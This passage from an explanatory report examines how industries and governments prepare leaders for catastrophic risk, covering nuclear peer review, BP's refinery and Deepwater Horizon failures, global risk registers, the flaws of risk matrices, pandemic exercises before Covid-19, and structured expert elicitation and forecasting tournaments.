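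INPO runs courses for everyone from first-line supervisors to senior executives, according to Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed in Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. With MIT, it runs an intensive four-week course in reactor technology for utility executives from outside the nuclear side of the business, and it teaches company directors through Emory University's business school. The MIT course addresses a weakness in oversight, since someone who has spent a career in finance or gas-fired plants can't easily tell when a nuclear manager gives a poor answer. Place reports great demand for the leadership courses, but demand doesn't show that they improve decisions.

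The grades are better documented. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how they worked at the time. Every two years a team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, but never from the utility being inspected. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. They also watched operators handle simulated emergencies.

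INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown. At INPO's yearly conference, its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and read out every grade. Anyone whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honour that one former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

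Peer pressure was effective here because a bad accident at any one company would bring new rules and public hostility to all of them. Each therefore had a selfish reason to press the weakest to improve, and the executives understood reactors well enough to recognise an excuse. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little incentive to prevent harm to others beyond that amount. Peer pressure partly corrects this because some of that harm falls on the companies judging the firm, though harm to the general public still counts only indirectly.

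Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' mutual insurer, charged lower premiums to sites with top INPO grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its coverage. The insurer covers damage to the plants themselves, and a federal law limits what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, so these premiums do not reflect the full harm a meltdown could do.

INPO could be slow to get results. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. INPO helped bring about the dismissal of the utility's leadership only in 1988, after a shutdown. The grades are also secret, which probably makes the inspectors and managers more candid but prevents investors and local residents from using the results. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems at particular plants.

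The oil spill commission admired this system but warned that it worked only alongside government regulation. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it fundamentally flawed, after firms such as Bear Stearns failed to assess the risk of a sharp fall in house prices.

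### What BP's injury rates concealed

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review, and BP set up an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) found that BP had neglected the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means protecting workers from everyday accidents such as slips and sprains, while process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control through sound design, maintenance and hazard analysis.

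The panel concluded, in a summary quoted by CBS News, that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

Directors can easily mistake a fall in minor injuries for a fall in the risk of an explosion. A refinery might have 50 minor injuries a year and an explosion every 30 years on average. Handrails and better gloves might halve the injuries without changing the chance of an explosion. The directors would see injuries falling every quarter, and in about 97% of years there would be no explosion to show them that the risk remained. According to the Chemical Safety Board, BP also rewarded managers for personal safety, so the company was paying them to improve the less important measure.

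BP had other warnings. Twenty-three people had died at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion. In 2002 BP considered replacing the outdated equipment that later caused the blast, but decided against it, partly because of the cost. BP set targets for budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, although much of the plant was in disrepair. After three dangerous accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. But the Chemical Safety Board found no systematic review of BP's refineries worldwide.

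BP's board had relied on what managers told it about process safety, and Baker and colleagues found that it had not made sure those managers ran an effective system. They recommended that the board itself monitor safety at the refineries and hire an independent expert to report on progress every year for at least five years. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* that "safety culture is created at the top". Her agency also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

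In the report for 2009, the independent expert found that BP's American refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones, though much work remained. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven people. The oil spill that followed was the largest in American waters.

Because the panel had examined only refineries, the disaster is weak evidence against its specific recommendations, but much stronger evidence that BP had not applied the lesson of Texas City to the rest of its business. BP's sustainability review for 2009 still reported that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999. The company's drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent.

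BP also depended on the judgement of its contractors. Halliburton used a cement mix that had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests. A few weeks before the explosion, consultants surveyed staff at Transocean, which owned the rig, and rated the Deepwater Horizon "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. That rating would have reassured an executive who read nothing else, but 46% of the crew members who responded to the same survey thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting danger.

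### The questions the OECD asks leaders

The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) turns such lessons into guidance for directors and chief executives in chemicals, oil and other hazardous industries. Regulators and companies, including Shell and Dow Corning, wrote it together. They wanted leaders to show a "chronic sense of unease", which means not relaxing even after ten years without an accident. They also wanted leaders to react strongly to weak signals and accept that this would cause more false alarms.

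In one prompt, leaders consider how they would first react if an operator shut down a plant that was expensive to run. This is a good test because staff will remember an angry phone call longer than the safety policy. In another, leaders consider whether they know how their business decisions will affect a site's risk several years from now.

The main exercise is a list of 39 questions under five headings. The table below gives one shortened question from each heading and a failure it might have exposed.

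| Heading | Question for the leader | A relevant failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and culture | Do you remove barriers to reporting bad news? | Texas City, where managers did not encourage it |
| Risk awareness | When you cut budgets, do you consider each site's age and condition? | The 25% cuts at Texas City |
| Information | Do your indicators show trends that could lead to a major accident? | BP's reliance on injury rates |
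| Competence | Do you consider the risks that contractors bring in? | Halliburton's cement on the Deepwater Horizon |
| Action | Are you accountable for completing the corrective actions from investigations? | BP's response to Grangemouth |

Leaders have to answer without passing the list to their safety manager. They score 1 if the answer is yes and they can easily demonstrate it, 2 if they are unsure or work is under way, and 3 if they think there is a gap. Then they discuss the gaps with their staff. The best feature of the exercise is that leaders must be able to demonstrate a yes, since otherwise almost any chief executive would claim to welcome bad news. One question asks whether the leaders have had any training in process safety governance themselves.

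The exercise is still a self-assessment, so someone who misunderstands a danger can confidently give a wrong answer, and no peer or insurer checks it as they would under INPO. BP's managers before 2005 might well have said that their indicators were fine. The OECD also appeals largely to the company's own interests, warning that a major accident could wipe out profits. It cites the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, which cost more than €1.25 billion. The argument is persuasive for accidents of that size, but it gives a company no extra reason to prevent harm far greater than the company's own value.

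The OECD published the guidance in December 2012, after the accidents at Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, so neither can be used to judge whether it works. The organisation's wider principles on chemical accidents still refer senior leaders to it. No one seems to have compared accident rates between companies whose directors answered the questions and those whose directors did not.

### Safer reactors, and three meltdowns in Japan

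The strongest claims of success come from the nuclear industry. INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns had dropped from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average plant, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. More recently, Place told Gallier that the industry has beaten INPO's target every year since 2020 for reducing events that could be precursors of more serious ones.

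Output mainly measures reliability, but the drop in shutdowns is also relevant to the risk of catastrophe. Many shutdowns begin with the kind of fault that starts an event tree. The frequency of every path through the tree is proportional to the frequency of that fault, including paths where the backups fail from a shared cause. If such faults become seven times rarer and the backups stay as good as before, meltdowns also become seven times rarer.

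It is unclear how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and owners earned more when their plants kept running. Every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group. Ellis was also describing the success of an organisation he ran.

The absence of another American meltdown is weak evidence that reactors became safer. About 100 reactors running for 30 years make 3,000 reactor-years. If the 1975 estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right from the start, the chance of no meltdown in that time was about 86%, even without any improvement. If the true rate was five times higher, the chance was still 47%.

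In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant, emergency power came on and cooled the reactors as designed. Then an unusually large tsunami flooded the site, the emergency power began to fail, and three reactor cores melted. These meltdowns were not independent, because the same flood reached all three reactors. Treating them as independent, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of each reactor melting in a year, would wrongly put the chance of all three melting in the same year at about 1 in 8 trillion.

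INPO did not oversee Fukushima, so the accident does not directly test its methods. But Japan's nuclear operators belonged to a worldwide association, founded by operators after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, whose members shared lessons and reviewed each other's plants. Peer review did not prevent the meltdowns. Reviewers from the same industry may share its assumptions, such as how high a tsunami to expect.

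The danger from outside the plant was also an old idea. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues said they were unconvinced by Rasmussen's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk, and the NRC's 1990 assessment covered accidents caused by earthquakes and flooding. In 2022 chief nuclear officers from the United States and Canada toured the wrecked plant during a forum that INPO held with its Japanese counterpart.

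## Lists of global risks and pandemic exercises, 2000 to 2022

The training that followed Three Mile Island and Texas City dealt with dangers each industry already knew about. Ministers and large investors have to compare dangers that no single industry covers, such as a pandemic, a war and a failure of the power grid. From about 2000, philosophers, business organisations and governments compiled lists of such dangers. Senior leaders also rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19 tested their preparations in 2020.

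### What the lists contain

Bostrom defined existential risk in 2002 and listed four ways it might come about. "Bangs" cause sudden extinction. In "crunches" people survive, but humanity never develops much further. In "shrieks" an advanced civilisation achieves only a small part of what would be desirable, perhaps under a permanent world dictatorship. In "whimpers" such a civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

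Bostrom ranked eleven "bangs", or sudden disasters that would cause human extinction, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, through the release of bacterium-sized machines that copy themselves and consume living matter. Nuclear war was second, badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was fourth, and an engineered virus was fifth. Natural disease came ninth and runaway global warming last. He left out solar flares and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to end humanity.

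The ranking and the estimate that the chance of an existential disaster was at least 25% were one philosopher's opinions, offered as a basis for discussion. The top entry now looks less justified, because nobody has come close to building the machines it describes, but governments and businesses have since added AI to their own lists of risks.

The World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, has published a list of global risks every year since 2006. The latest edition, the *Global Risks Report 2026*, ranks 33 risks by how severe survey respondents expect them to be. Over two years, the top three are geoeconomic confrontation (countries using trade, sanctions and investment as weapons), misinformation and social polarisation. Over ten years, they are extreme weather, loss of biodiversity and critical changes to the Earth's natural systems.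 The harmful effects of AI rise from 30th in the two-year ranking to 5th in the ten-year ranking, the largest rise of any risk. The list groups nuclear war with chemical and biological weapons in a single entry, though inflation and labour shortages each have their own.

Britain's government has published a national risk register since 2008, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The register is the public version of a classified assessment. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 risks, up from 89 the year before. The additions include a cyberattack on water supplies, a widespread failure of digital systems and interference in democracy. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters*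 (2026) identifies a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the two most severe risks in the July 2026 edition.

AI does not have its own entry in the national register. The UK Government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists it as one of 26 "chronic" risks, which do gradual damage over years. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the technology ministry's own AI risk register included them. The national register published five months later still treated AI as a chronic risk.

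In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Act, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on global catastrophic and existential risk every ten years. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a list of threats, even very unlikely ones. The Act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. It defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, so it excludes a permanent world dictatorship, which Bostrom would include.

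The Act also requires a strategy for keeping civilians alive after a catastrophe. Planners must assume that infrastructure has failed at several levels, that state governments can barely function and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. An exercise must then test the strategy. But the U.S. Code gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The U.S. Senate's earlier bill, the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have set up a committee of government agencies, but the final law does not. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* reports that the department published its first assessment, prepared by RAND, in 2024. The law had set a deadline of December 2023.

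The table compares the four lists. For the Forum, it gives the two-year rank and then the ten-year rank.

| Hazard | Bostrom, 2002 | Forum, 2026 | UK register, 2026 | US Act, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 2nd of 11 | Shared weapons entry, 28th then 20th | Nuclear miscalculation by other countries; some sensitive risks are unpublished | Named |
| Engineered pandemic | 5th | Shares the weapons entry | Biological attacks | Not separate from other pandemics |
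| Natural pandemic | 9th | 27th then 22nd | Catastrophic, 5–25% chance in five years | Named |
| Climate extremes | 11th, runaway warming only | Extreme weather, 4th then 1st | Floods, heat and cold; climate change is chronic | Named if sudden and severe |
| AI | 4th | 30th then 5th | Chronic | Only as an emerging technology |
| Nanotechnology | 1st if deliberate, 6th if accidental | No separate entry | No entry | Only as an emerging technology |
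| Space weather | Excluded | No separate entry | Listed | Not named |
| Infrastructure failure | No entry | 22nd then 23rd | Many entries | A consequence of other threats |

Smaller organisations publish lists too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids, weapons of mass destruction and military uses of AI.

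### Why the lists disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different time horizons. British officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years, and of an attack over two, because threats from people change faster. A hazard with a 0.03% chance each year has a 0.15% chance over five years, which puts it in the register's lowest likelihood band. Over the 30 years in the American law, the chance is about 0.9%. With a two-year horizon, officials also judge the likelihood of a biological attack by what attackers can do now, even if the skill required is falling quickly.

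Moving long-term dangers to a separate list avoids this problem but makes them harder to compare with other risks. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) covers acute risks, meaning sudden emergencies. Officials analyse chronic risks by a different method because they think ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. They class AI as a chronic risk, so it does not appear on the chart that compares a pandemic with a flood, and a minister who starts with the worst risks on that chart will not find it.

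The results also depend on who responds. Of the people who answered the World Economic Forum's survey, 38% worked in business, 24% in academia and 10% in government. The Forum averaged their severity ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. If a fifth of them thought AI could end humanity and rated it 7, while everyone else rated it 4, its average would be 4.6 and it would rank below a risk that everyone rated 5. The scale also stops at 7, so a respondent who gives a deep recession the top score cannot rate human extinction any higher.

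The Forum says AI may rank low on the two-year list because respondents see the danger as distant, or as part of other risks such as war and misinformation. The ranking is best read as a record of what well-connected people worry about, and it can change quickly. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in a year to top the two-year list, but it is only 19th on the ten-year list.

The lists also use very different cut-offs for severity. Bostrom counted only disasters from which humanity could not recover, so his list omits power cuts. The Forum counts anything that would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) sets its highest band for deaths, "catastrophic", at just above 1,000, and officials score mainly the harm within Britain even when the disaster happens abroad. Bostrom and Cirkovic's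 example of a global catastrophe had 10 million deaths, about ten thousand times as many. The register also excludes highly unlikely extremes, so a director cannot take the absence of existential risks from it as evidence that there are none.

### The risk matrix and its faults

The British register places its risks on a risk matrix, as many companies do. The 2023 and 2025 editions used these bands. (Officials also score economic damage and several other kinds of harm, then combine the scores.)

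| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 |

In a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Four invented risks, scored on deaths alone, show two of the faults of such grids.

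| Invented risk | Chance | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam collapse | 4.8% | 960 | 3 | 4 | 46 |
| Chemical leak | 6% | 210 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Stadium fire | 2% | 1,100 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1.1 million | 3 | 5 | 22,000 |

The matrix ranks the chemical leak above the dam collapse because they have the same impact score and the leak has a higher likelihood score. But the dam collapse has more than three times as many expected deaths, because its likelihood and impact are both just below the top of their bands, while the leak's are just above the bottom.

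The stadium fire and the pandemic are in the same square of the matrix, although the pandemic would kill a thousand times as many people. If one safeguard could halve the chance of the fire and another could halve the chance of the pandemic at the same cost, the matrix would give no reason to prefer the second. The first would prevent an expected 11 deaths, and the second would prevent 11,000.

Some companies multiply the scores for likelihood and severity, which can rank the largest dangers below smaller ones. A 0.1% chance of a million deaths scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 20% chance of 30 deaths scores 4 × 2 = 8, even though the expected toll is 1,000 deaths for the first and 6 for the second.

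Cox also proved that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a common pattern among accidents. In a simple example, likelihood and severity are each split into low and high bands at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it "low". One with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is high on one scale and low on the other, so it is rated "medium". But multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.14 for the "low" hazard and only 0.065 for the "medium" one. The same reversal occurs for every such pair, so a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random.

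Defenders reply that a matrix is for sorting and discussing risks, and that nobody should use it alone to set a budget. The British register's stated purpose is to help people compare risks and plan for emergencies. Many emergencies need the same hospital beds and backup generators, so their exact order matters less. The register's bands grow roughly fivefold at each step, so risks of very different sizes fit on one page. Officials also attach a confidence rating to each score. The estimated probability of a rare event might be wrong by a factor of ten, which makes a calculated ranking less exact than it looks.

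The last point largely excuses the mistake about the dam and the leak, since a threefold difference is smaller than the likely error, but it does not excuse putting the fire and the pandemic together. That fault is also easy to fix, because if the bands for deaths kept growing fivefold, eleven would cover the whole population of Britain. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws lessons from a review of the register's methods, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty, which a single point on a grid cannot show.

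The scores also depend heavily on which scenario officials choose and how they assess it. The failure of water supplies had the lowest impact score, 1, in the 2025 register. Officials raised it to 5 in 2026 after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

### Four rehearsals for a pandemic

In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre and three partner organisations ran Dark Winter, a two-day exercise at an air force base near Washington. The former senator Sam Nunn played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Other former officials and serving experts played the other members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in three states, and the government had only about 12 million doses of vaccine. After 13 simulated days the country had 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and the vaccine had nearly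 run out.

*Shining Light on "Dark Winter"*, by the exercise's organisers, O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby, concluded that senior leaders were unfamiliar with biological attacks and with the choices they would face, and that the shortage of vaccine had removed most of the good options. The exercise assumed that each patient infected ten others, which made the outbreak unusually fast. Gani and Leach estimated later in 2001, from historical outbreaks, that the number was between 3.5 and 6. Three rounds of infection turn one case into 1,000 at the exercise's rate, but only 125 if each patient infects five.

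Britain's Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people over three days, including serving ministers, officials, health managers and local emergency planners. They responded to a simulated influenza pandemic that might infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report found the country's preparedness "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons on matters such as caring for patients outside hospital and handling large numbers of bodies. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a copy.

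Johns Hopkins ran Clade X, a pandemic exercise, in May 2018. The players included former Senate leader Tom Daschle, serving member of Congress Susan Brooks, and Julie Gerberding, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the scenario, an extremist group engineered a virus that killed about 150 million people worldwide in 20 months. The organisers' recommendations included that the United States become able to make vaccines for new diseases within months instead of years, and that governments agree on controls for research that could make pandemics more likely.

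The World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation co-hosted Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019. Many of the 15 players came from business, including Lufthansa, Johnson & Johnson and Marriott. George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, also took part. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passed from bats to pigs to people and killed 65 million in 18 months. The organisers asked companies to recognise what a pandemic would cost them and to press governments to prepare better. They also wanted plans to keep trade moving and to counter false information.

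About ten weeks later, China reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan. The Forum's next report, in January 2020, ranked infectious diseases only tenth by impact and left them out of its ten most likely risks. Its respondents had answered before the outbreak, but the Forum had warned about pandemics in its 2006 report.

### What was ready when Covid-19 came

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, published in July 2024, that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had prepared for the wrong pandemic. In October 2019 an international index of health security had ranked Britain second in the world for preparedness, behind the United States.

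The government's risk register contributed to Britain's poor preparation for Covid-19. Its worst-case pandemic was always influenza, and the 2017 edition listed other new diseases separately, with an estimated toll of up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was one of these other diseases, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The Inquiry criticised officials for relying on a single scenario and for planning to cope with a disease instead of stopping its spread. It also found that they had paid too little attention to how risks combine and to who would be most vulnerable, and that their assessments had too little connection with their plans. The only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government abandoned it almost as soon as Covid-19 arrived.

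Cygnus repeated this mistake, because its players assumed they could not contain the flu and so managed its consequences. Exercise Alice, a much smaller British exercise earlier in 2016, was a more useful rehearsal for 2020. It involved MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and its participants, who were health officials rather than ministers, called for work on contact tracing, quarantine and self-isolation, which Britain lacked at scale that year.

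According to evidence before the Inquiry, officials had completed only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work, and the board in charge of pandemic flu readiness did not meet for a year from November 2018.

| Lesson | Exercise | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Hold enough smallpox vaccine | Dark Winter | Done, but useless against a coronavirus |
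| Be able to expand health and social care | Cygnus | Incomplete |
| Plan contact tracing and quarantine | Alice | No system that could expand quickly |
| Make new vaccines within months | Clade X | No standing system, but earlier research made it possible |
| Get companies to press for preparedness | Event 201 | Only ten weeks had passed |

Vaccines were the main success of the pandemic response. Britain approved one in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Clade X's organisers had correctly identified that vaccines would matter most, but the exercise deserves little credit for this one, which relied on years of research into messenger RNA and earlier coronaviruses.

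The Inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, followed soon afterwards by a published report on the lessons. It also wanted officials to assess a wider range of scenarios, and outsiders to challenge their advice. The government held a large exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. Instead of influenza, its risk register now describes an unknown "disease X" that causes symptoms in up to half the population.

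### Naming, rehearsing and paying

Britain had listed a pandemic in every risk register since 2008 and rehearsed one with serving ministers, so ignorance can't explain the lack of preparation. Severe space weather, which is also in the register, may be a similar case. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that officials only partly understood how different sectors planned to respond and had tested few of the plans in exercises.

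Governments seem most willing to pay for preparations after an attack or an outbreak. The United States ordered enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population within months of Dark Winter, but only after the September 11 attacks and a series of anthrax letters. South Korea built up its testing and contact tracing after MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, and it controlled the first wave of Covid-19 far better than Britain did. In Britain, by contrast, government advisers recommended adding protective gowns to the pandemic stockpile in June 2019, but it still had none when Covid-19 arrived.

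The international funding requested and pledged for pandemic prevention and preparedness is small compared with the expected loss from pandemics. The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that Covid-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. The current British register puts the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. Even at 1%, a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 represents an expected loss of $138 billion a year, not counting deaths. In 2021 a G20 expert panel asked for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding, which would pay for itself if it reduced the expected loss by about 11%. When a new international Pandemic Fund opened in November 2022, donors had pledged about $1.4 billion.

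Pandemic prevention is a public good, so governments and companies are both tempted to leave the cost to others. Official advice to companies does little to change this. The UK Government's 2026 guide suggests that businesses prepare for a pandemic by reviewing their plans for staff absences and disrupted supplies, which would help them keep running but would not make a pandemic less likely.

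## Forecasts and expert judgement for events without precedent, 2011 to 2026

British officials can estimate the chance of a pandemic from past ones. For dangers with no such record, like an engineered plague or AI systems that escape human control, specialists' estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing probability estimates from specialists and combining them. It is more careful than believing the most convincing specialist, which mostly rewards confidence and seniority. A course at the University of Cambridge teaches methods of this kind.

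### Questioning a panel

Researchers at RAND developed the best-known procedure, Delphi, in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Anonymity lets junior scientists contradict famous ones, who can back down without embarrassment. But the experts have little direct contact, so two people can read a question differently in every round without noticing. Traditional Delphi also aims for consensus, which can hide disagreements a board should know about.

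The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation. Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, sets out the steps:

1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private first estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and show each expert how the others answered.
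4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means.
5. Each expert gives a second estimate, again anonymously, and the organisers combine these.

The experts do not have to agree at the end. To estimate a quantity, such as the number of deaths in an outbreak, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the true value is in that range. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less likely to fix on one number and add a token margin around it.

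Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups and scored their answers once the outcomes were known. They report that the protocol can improve judgements at a manageable cost. This is useful evidence about the procedure, but it may not apply to events without precedent, because reefs have a long scientific record and the outcomes came soon enough to check.

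IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions in their field to which the organisers already know the answers. For each question, the expert gives a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. On 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges would contain about 18 of the true answers. An overconfident expert's ranges might contain only nine, and that expert would get little or no weight. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can capture the true answer with a wide enough range.

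Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and their test scores give them weights of 60%, 35% and 5%. The combined estimate is 1.4%. If the expert who said 20% had scored best and the weights were reversed, it would be 12.4%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of test questions. A virologist might score very well on questions about past influenza seasons but have no special knowledge of what a terrorist group will attempt.

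Organisers can add Cooke's weights to the IDEA protocol, as Hemming has described. There is no agreed best procedure. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compared five for use in healthcare because they found no guidance on which to choose. Many organisations use no formal procedure. According to *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, conservation managers still collect expert opinions mostly informally, perhaps because formal methods take time and money.

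### The American forecasting tournaments

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year contest to find out what makes forecasts more accurate. Five university-based teams submitted daily probabilities on political and economic questions, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, was led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

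IARPA graded the teams with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a forecaster's probabilities for all possible outcomes. The error is the probability minus 1 if the outcome happened, and the probability itself if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. A forecaster who gives a president a 60% chance of staying in office and a 40% chance of losing it scores 0.32 if the president stays and 0.72 if the president loses office.

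- If the president stays, the score is (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32.
- If the president goes, it is (0.6 − 0)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.72.

Answering 50% to every such question scores 0.5. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or being too cautious.

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams, and "tracking" (putting the best forecasters together) each improved calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not. Someone who gave the long-run average as the probability for every question could be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, and their forecasts would be of little use to a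 decision-maker.

The training is the part a course for executives could most easily copy. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a module that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. In each of the four years, people who took it had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than an untrained control group. A 10% improvement would take a score of 0.40 to 0.36, which is about the same as giving the right answer a 58% chance every time instead of 55%. The gain is modest, but little other management training of this length has such good evidence for it. The participants were volunteers answering questions, however, so the experiment does not show that the training would improve directors' decisions.

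Each year the project named its top 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams, where they became even more accurate. These teams, training, incentives and better ways of combining forecasts all helped the project beat the simple average of the crowd (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a later study by Mellers found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

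### From one year to the year 2100

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon resolved, so they could learn from their mistakes and try again hundreds of times. Forecasters have had no such practice with human extinction, which would leave no one to score their forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, make a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They point out that AI researchers know the field but have no special skill at forecasting, that superforecasters have the skill but no special knowledge of the field, and that there is no evidence for how to weigh one group against the other.

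The Brier score is also poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. If one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance, another gives each a 1% chance, and none of them happens, both have almost perfect scores, with averages that differ by only 0.0002. Even if the true chance of each was 1%, there was a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none would happen. An excellent record on elections and trade disputes is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%, which for a catastrophe is a tenfold difference in expected deaths.

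*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the research paper behind the largest tournament on existential risk, accepts that forecasts might improve only for events one to five years ahead. It argues that even this could save a great many lives.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

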